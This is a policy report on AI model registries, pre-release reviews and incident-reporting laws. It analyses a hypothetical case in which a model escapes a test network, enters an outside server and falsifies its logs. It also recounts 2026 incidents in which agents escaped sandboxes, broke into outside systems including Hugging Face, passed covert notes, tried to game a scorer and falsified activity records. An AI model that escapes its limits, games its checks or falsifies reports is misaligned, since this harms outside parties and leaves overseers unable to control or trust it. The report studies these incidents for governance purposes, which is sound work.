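The EU has the rule closest to pre-registration. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk or the developer knows that it will. The developer must do this without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and developers allocate compute in advance, so the two weeks can start while the model is still in training.

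The notification only has to contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, though the developer may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept those arguments. It also publishes a list of models with systemic risk and can designate a model whose developer failed to notify. The developer keeps more detailed technical documentation and provides it if the Commission's AI Office asks. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but it takes on further duties, including testing the model, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

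The Act also provides for a register of high-risk AI systems in areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *AI Model Registries* describes it as mainly a directory of contacts. Registration depends on what a system is for, so officials would learn little from the register about a general-purpose model with no fixed use.

China's registry has a different purpose, which is mainly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. As *AI Model Registries* described it in 2024, a 2021 rule created the registry and further rules expanded it over the next two years. Developers must register algorithms that generate new content or have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". They file after release, within ten days of publication, and provide basic data such as the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. A model with a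 dangerous technical skill but no public audience would not obviously need a filing.

The United States once had a reporting rule that covered training before it began. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it, who owned the weights and the results of red-teaming. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the following six months. No model had passed the 10²⁶ threshold by then. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before it had produced much experience for other governments to learn from.

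Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on developers to volunteer and has no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The same section of the order rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit.

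An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day review. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could fit the review into their other release preparations. He also wrote that the process was for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version number. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so two days of access would apparently satisfy the order.

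Outsiders cannot tell how the process works in practice. The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October. The Congressional Research Service says gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the dangers.

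| Rule | Trigger | When the developer acts | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | During training or soon after, within two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Binding |
| China's algorithm registry | Generated content or influence on public opinion | After release, within ten days | Provider's name, field of use, self-assessment | Binding |
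| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological models | Before and during training | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, red-teaming results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Before release to trusted partners | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Voluntary |

A developer could not file one form for all three existing systems, because the rules measure different things and require the information at different times.

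### Working out the compute

A developer can estimate whether a planned model will pass a compute threshold with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to run the model and about four to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of about six. The developer plans the numbers of parameters and tokens in advance, so it knows approximately how much compute the training run will use before it starts.

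A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would require an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

| Threshold | The example model | Filing due? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (registry proposal and the revoked US order) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 10¹⁴ training tokens (registry proposal) | 2 × 10¹³ | No |
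| 10¹² active parameters (registry proposal) | 2 × 10¹¹ | No |
| 10²³ FLOP in a dangerous field (registry proposal) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Only if the model specialises in such a field or makes it easier to enter |

So the same model can need a filing in the EU but not under the registry proposal's general thresholds. If tests showed that it made cyberattacks much easier, the proposal would cover it too, because it is far above the lower threshold for dangerous fields. The developer would only find out whether that threshold applies by testing the finished model.

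Changes to the training plan can move a model across a threshold. With 8 × 10¹² tokens instead of 2 × 10¹³, the estimate falls to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would need about four times the original amount of data. A model's total size can also be a poor guide to its training compute, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. The formula should then count only the active parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters in total and 10¹¹ active would be five times as large as the one in the example, but would use half the compute on the same data.

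### Weak points and proposed remedies

The most familiar criticism is that compute is a poor proxy for capability. Algorithms improve, as Belfield concedes, and specialised models can be dangerous at a small scale. The proposals also disagree on how to adjust the threshold. Belfield describes one that rises over time to keep covering only a few frontier models, whereas *AI Model Registries* points out that a future model will be able to do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

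The proposed remedies are to combine compute with other triggers and to revise them regularly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and recommend that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. *AI Model Registries* would switch to capability tests once those are good enough. Executive Order 14409 already uses such a test for cyber capability, but officials can only run it on a model that exists. The order's threshold is also secret, so a developer has to ask whether a model is covered. Compute still seems the better trigger for notice before training, and capability for duties before release.

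A developer might also keep later training out of the count by stopping just below a threshold, releasing the model and then continuing to improve it. The registry proposal therefore counts retraining and later training stages together with the original run. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain how to read it, likewise count everything done to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and generating synthetic training data.

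Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The small model picks up part of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the model in the example writes all the training text for a smaller one with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 5 × 10¹² tokens. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, one-fortieth of what the large one needed. Adding the compute that the large model used to write the text, at two operations per parameter and token, brings the total to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the EU threshold. This is another reason to have a trigger based on capability, since only that would reliably catch such a model.

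A bigger problem, given the testing incidents of 2026, is that developers may use a model internally before they have to file anything. *AI Model Registries* acknowledged in 2024 that a model could do harm before release, through loss of control during testing or theft of its weights. It still chose public release as the deadline, because earlier oversight would need far more government capacity and cooperation from developers, and because release exposes a model to many more people. That was a reasonable compromise at the time, but it would not have covered the 2026 incidents.

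Belfield's notice before training would close most of this gap. The objection that it would overload officials with paperwork about abandoned experiments is weaker if only the few largest runs each year require notice. A developer could file a short notice before training and complete it before release, when it knows what the model can do. OpenAI has also suggested periodic independent assessments of developers above a certain level of capability, in a June 2026 blueprint for US law that Khan reviews. These would also examine powerful models in internal use, including those the company never plans to release, though a model could be in use for some time before the next assessment.

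Developers also worry that filings will reveal trade secrets. A description of a model's design or training data would be valuable to a competitor, and it could help someone less scrupulous build a similar model. A government register would also be an attractive target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the US process, which would concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems.

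*AI Model Registries* proposes a short filing and a confidential register. But secrecy could let a developer hide an embarrassing test result by calling it proprietary. Khan suggests that developers publish a redacted report and file the complete version with a regulator, who can check what was redacted. Somebody would also have to settle disputes over redactions.

International sharing makes this harder because each additional government with access could leak a filing. Governments could share only what they need to identify a model, such as its name, version, approximate compute and a contact, and leave the rest with the authority that received the filing. Even this limited sharing may be difficult with the United States. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing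 their models with other governments.

### Reviews that cannot stop a release

Many governments might want more than a filing but less than a licence, and OpenAI's blueprint describes one such compromise. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release, once the center has enough staff and expertise. The center could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

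Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that "mandatory" in this design comes close to meaning "advisory". In practice the center would be a well-funded government team that looks for faults and makes developers disclose what it finds. This has some value because a company that releases a model against published advice risks its reputation, and the blueprint would preserve liability for severe harm. Khan thinks the combination is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because compensation does not undo an attack or a loss of control.

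Because the review has a deadline, whether a model is examined depends on the center's capacity. If the center could complete two evaluations in the time allowed and five developers submitted models in the same month, three models could be released unexamined even though every developer had followed the rules. Scrutiny would be weakest when several developers were racing to release new models. Khan proposes either funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations or a limited extension when the center runs late. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year. Khan expects most of the difficulty to come from hiring scarce experts and building classified computing facilities, since running the tests is comparatively cheap.

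There is a serious argument for leaving the final decision with the developer. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model is a legitimate aim. An official with the power to block a model could use it to favour one company or to suppress a product for political reasons. Anthropic's plan would carry more of that risk in exchange for a way to stop a dangerous release.

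The existing US process gives the reviewer even less formal power than OpenAI's blueprint would, since companies can opt out. But the June directive to Anthropic showed that the government has other ways to intervene. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, American developers already need something like a licence, but there are no published criteria for getting one.

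## What mandatory incident reporting requires

After registering or reviewing a model, an authority still needs to know when something goes wrong with it. Several jurisdictions have laws that require companies to report serious incidents, but most of these laws cover only events that injured someone or caused grave damage. If a model escapes from a test but harms nobody, its developer may not have to report the escape, even if it is alarming.

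### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. It looks at how nine American industries made those choices: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm |
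| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with other bodies, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

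The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people describe their mistakes less freely to an official who can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

American aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation workers can report voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA handed over to the space agency, NASA. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that had not been found through any other source.

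The railways copied this model with much less success. NASA runs their system too, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator is evidently not enough if companies don't want to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing to take part as airlines were. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. A regulator as close to AI companies as the FAA is to airlines could also come to serve the companies' interests.

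The choice of who can report depends on who knows about the harm. Pesticides can hurt farm workers as well as people who later eat the crop, so the American system draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments. Knowledge of AI incidents may be spread just as widely. Volunteers collect public reports in databases such as the AI Incident Database, but Wei and Heim find that these databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

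The type of incident affects how widely officials can share a report. Wei and Heim define safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system and security as protecting the system from outsiders. If an agent breaks into another company during a test, its developer has had a safety incident, although the victim would call it a security breach. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, whereas people need to know about safety hazards to avoid them. Most safety reporting systems do not cover rights incidents, such as violations of civil liberties.

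Harm usually comes at the end of a chain of events, and a law can require a report at any point along it. For example, an unnoticed internet connection on a test network is a hazard. It becomes a "situation" when a capable agent starts running on the network. If the agent gets out, the event is a near miss if nobody is harmed and a harm event if, say, the agent wrecks someone's server.

Near misses are far more common than harm, at least in medicine. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

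Most mandates cover only severe harm and leave other incidents to voluntary reporting. Besides informing officials, mandates may change how companies behave. A 2023 study by Kesari found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies took more care. Kesari also found that companies used gaps in the rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

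Anonymity is most useful to individuals who fear retaliation. When companies have to report, most systems either name them publicly or keep their names confidential. Somebody then has to investigate each report, compare it with others and check that the remedy works. Fragmented rules make this harder. The United States has at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, and some of the requirements duplicate each other.

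These lessons come from one country, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits. Their cases are better evidence of how to build a reporting system than of how much it would improve safety.

### What the laws require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of the AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal).

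Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system's malfunction, or some other incident involving it, must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
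- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not include near misses.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, sets the reporting deadlines that Article 55 does not specify. Its chapter on serious risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

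If a developer learns on 1 March that its model may have contributed to a patient's death, its first report is due by 11 March. This report covers the dates, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the death and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe any related patterns the developer has noticed, which can include near misses.

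The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. As act legal points out, the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last, so an official could mistake an early guess for a settled finding.

Article 73 of the Act will separately require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A general-purpose model could run inside such a system, so one event could lead to reports from two companies.

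California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events (quoted in full in Sidhu et al.). The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, including changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

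A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text of the law on CounselStack requires officials to consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security first. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law.

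New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what they must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, which could spare developers some of the duplicate reporting found in cybersecurity.

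Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when AI agents break out of their test environments, so US reporting duties come mainly from the states.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
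| Law | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Four kinds of serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Three kinds of harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | Essentially as in California |
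| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | – |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act protects the information | Exempt from the public records law | – | – |
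| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only dangerous deception | Only dangerous deception | Only dangerous deception |

A dash means the table doesn't specify that point. For New York, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, also gives a 24-hour reporting deadline for imminent danger to life.

China's reporting duty instead concerns what a model produces. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services there have had to report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers would not obviously trigger this duty. Wei and Heim also list South Korea among the jurisdictions with a mandate for general-purpose AI, but do not describe it.

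### One escape under several definitions

The wording of these definitions matters most when a model does something dangerous but causes no harm. Suppose that in August the developer of Tarn, the invented model from the first section, tests how well it can attack a practice network. Tarn finds an overlooked connection, reaches the internet and opens a few public web pages. Engineers notice after 40 minutes and cut the connection.

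In one variation, Tarn also guesses a password and enters an outside company's server, but copies and changes nothing. In a second, it enters no server but falsifies its activity log to hide from the engineers that it got out. The table shows whether the developer would have to report each version of the case, and whether it would count under two broader definitions that carry no legal duty.

| Definition | Tarn escapes | It also enters a server | It also falsifies the log |
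|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Doubtful | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Probably, within five days | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Possibly |
| AI Incident Database: harm or "near harm" | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps |
| Wei and Heim: harm, or an event that could have caused it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the laws clearly covers an escape by itself. In the three American states, loss of control is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured. Tarn's escape would still not be clearly covered if it had lasted a month, provided that Tarn hurt nobody and no catastrophe followed.

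The server intrusion matters in Europe because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition does not mention them, so a developer could argue that an intrusion without serious harm falls outside it. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. A developer that signed the Code would find it harder to avoid reporting the intrusion than one that chose another way to comply, but even a signatory could say that the breach was not serious.

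Falsifying the log makes no difference under the European rules, since nobody has suffered harm, but it might meet the fourth part of the American definition. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because the engineers were testing Tarn's ability to attack networks, not trying to make it deceive them. The developer would still have to decide whether its own model's deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception is sensible, because without it every test that got a model to deceive its testers would be a reportable incident, and developers would have a reason to test less.

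In one example of this gap, California officials said the July breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### High and low thresholds

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Tarn's developer would then have to report all three versions of the escape. The hospital figures support this proposal, since a law limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of the reported incidents. It is uncertain whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, and Wei and Heim make the comparison only conditionally.

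The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, opposes a broad reporting duty in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could overlook the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. It wants mandatory reports only for specific harms or thresholds, with voluntary reporting for near misses. Its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. The worry about too many reports is still reasonable, and Wei and Heim also warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value swamp the system.

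The number of reports would depend on who has to file them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Even if each company reported 20 near misses a year, the AI Office would receive 100 to 300 reports, which a small team could read. But the same experts warned that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, requiring companies to report does not give an authority the staff to respond.

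It is harder to decide what counts as a near miss. A broad reading of the Code's definition might include every request for help with a cyberattack that a model nearly answered. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses among the field's open problems. They also ask whether the same failure in many places is one incident or many. The Code partly answers this question by letting developers group similar incidents that occur within the reporting period.

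A law could avoid much of the argument over near misses by listing observable events instead of asking how close an event came to causing harm. Wei and Heim mention lists of reportable incidents, and thresholds based on a system's behaviour, as possible approaches. A rule might require a report whenever a model reaches a network its developer had not authorised, or disables a monitoring tool outside a test of that behaviour. Tarn's simple escape would then count, and nobody would have to estimate what might have happened. But lists go out of date, and a developer could have a dangerous new kind of failure that is not listed. A voluntary channel could pick up some of these failures until legislators revised the list.

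### Mandatory reports and candour

Companies also object that mandatory reporting makes people less frank. The Frontier Model Forum says developers will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. In March 2025, its six members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it does not give the details outsiders would need to judge that claim.

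There is some evidence from healthcare that fear of liability discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, so a reporting duty could leave investigators with less evidence than before.

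One answer is to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, much as American aviation does. Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed this in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. A developer would have to report Tarn's intrusion into the server, and an engineer who noticed a weaker warning sign could report it confidentially to a body with no power to punish. The railways' experience suggests that companies may stay away from a voluntary channel, so it would work better as an addition to mandatory reporting than as a replacement.

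GovAI proposes making mandatory reporting safer for developers by testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect those that report early and candidly. It would combine these with rules on what data developers must preserve and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The protection would need limits, because a careless developer could use complete immunity to escape responsibility for harm it should have prevented.

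The EU Code goes a small way in this direction. It requires developers that follow it to keep relevant records for at least five years, and it states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this statement to European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code does not promise that the AI Office will refrain from using a report against the company that sent it.

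The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines will produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already found the root cause. This is a good reason not to require a full explanation within three days, and neither the EU nor New York does. The Code allows the analysis to follow later, and New York asks for a short, plain statement. An early, incomplete report can still be useful because officials may need to warn others while the developer investigates.

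### Deployers and open models

Most of these duties fall on developers, who may be the last to hear about some incidents. A hospital might notice that an agent has opened the wrong patient files long before the company that trained the underlying model does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim write that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what happened.

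Open-weight models widen this gap because their developers cannot see what people do with the copies. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) summarises their memo on the RAISE Act, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. It describes a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might have no logs and no contact with the person responsible.

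Matias and Zhang see agents as another reason not to use compute thresholds to determine whom the law covers, since even a modest model can do considerable damage with the right tools and accounts. They would base coverage instead on how autonomously an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They would also extend reporting duties along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that deploy the agent.

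Existing laws partly address this. Members of the public can report incidents in California and New York, and developers that follow the EU Code must tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. Article 73 will cover suppliers of high-risk systems even if someone else trained the model. But a public channel depends on people who have no duty to use it, and a company that runs a modified open model on its own servers may be the only one that knows what went wrong.

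Extending the duty to deployers would burden smaller organizations, since a clinic or a small software company cannot employ people to write incident reports as easily as a frontier developer can. Thousands of deployers would also send far more reports than 15 developers. Officials in the pesticide system can gather information from many kinds of reporter, but doing so required a large network of agencies. A lighter duty might be enough for most deployers, such as telling the supplier promptly and filing with the authority only in cases of severe harm.

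Matias and Zhang suggest building infrastructure that makes reporting easier. They also want strong standards for disclosing and limiting conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some of those involved reasons to avoid reporting. They add that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method yet exists to minimise this. An investigator who relies on an agent's own account of an incident could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, even if the company reported everything it knew.

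## How reporting rules handled the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of these laws. In six cases, AI agents got into or took over computer systems they had no permission to use. News of them came variously from the developers, a victim, a journalist's question and outside researchers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
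|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | – | – | September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About a month before it told the government | 10 September, from OpenAI | September; the prime minister confirmed it |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face; European Commission by 21 July, from OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
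| Anthropic's Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Probably late July | European Commission by 30 July, from Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during an outside lab's test | – | – | – | After nearly two months, from Google |
| Meta's model enters an outside system | – | – | – | Days after OpenAI's disclosure, from Meta |

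A dash means the table gives no date. OpenAI did file an EU report on the wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers found the case before OpenAI or the authorities did.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare portal breach 84 days after it happened. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the government after discovering the breach, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. This means OpenAI took roughly 54 days to discover it. Google told the public about its case only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

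Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the breaches. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company found the three breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, probably because of what had happened at OpenAI. If that was the reason for the review, Anthropic found and published the breaches in nine days at most, after missing them for up to three months.

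Reporting deadlines generally start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a 72-hour deadline could have cut most of the last month from the Medicare delay. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that or Anthropic's three-month delay.

### What the Hugging Face investigations established

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of the six. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that traces it to May. The company was training and testing agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could fetch software from an internal server, and some began using it to leave notes for one another. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes.

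A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, added new restrictions and told the software's maker about the flaw. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

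Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had also informed law enforcement. OpenAI discovered its role partly by chance. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

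METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records it evaluated, always on a small scale.

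These findings depended on access that OpenAI controlled. Three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May incidents. The company's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report.

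METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. To its credit, it also acknowledges that while drafting its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next investigation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

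OpenAI's report covers the earlier warnings, and the security company CrowdStrike validated the report's key findings. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue in June and restarted testing in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remained "an open question".

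The cause of the agents' behaviour is also unsettled. OpenAI says the agents behind July's new message board came from a model trained while the first board was in use, so training may have rewarded the habit. METR could not examine this because the May training runs were out of scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, but narrower inquiries could make basic facts public sooner.

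### Why California required no report

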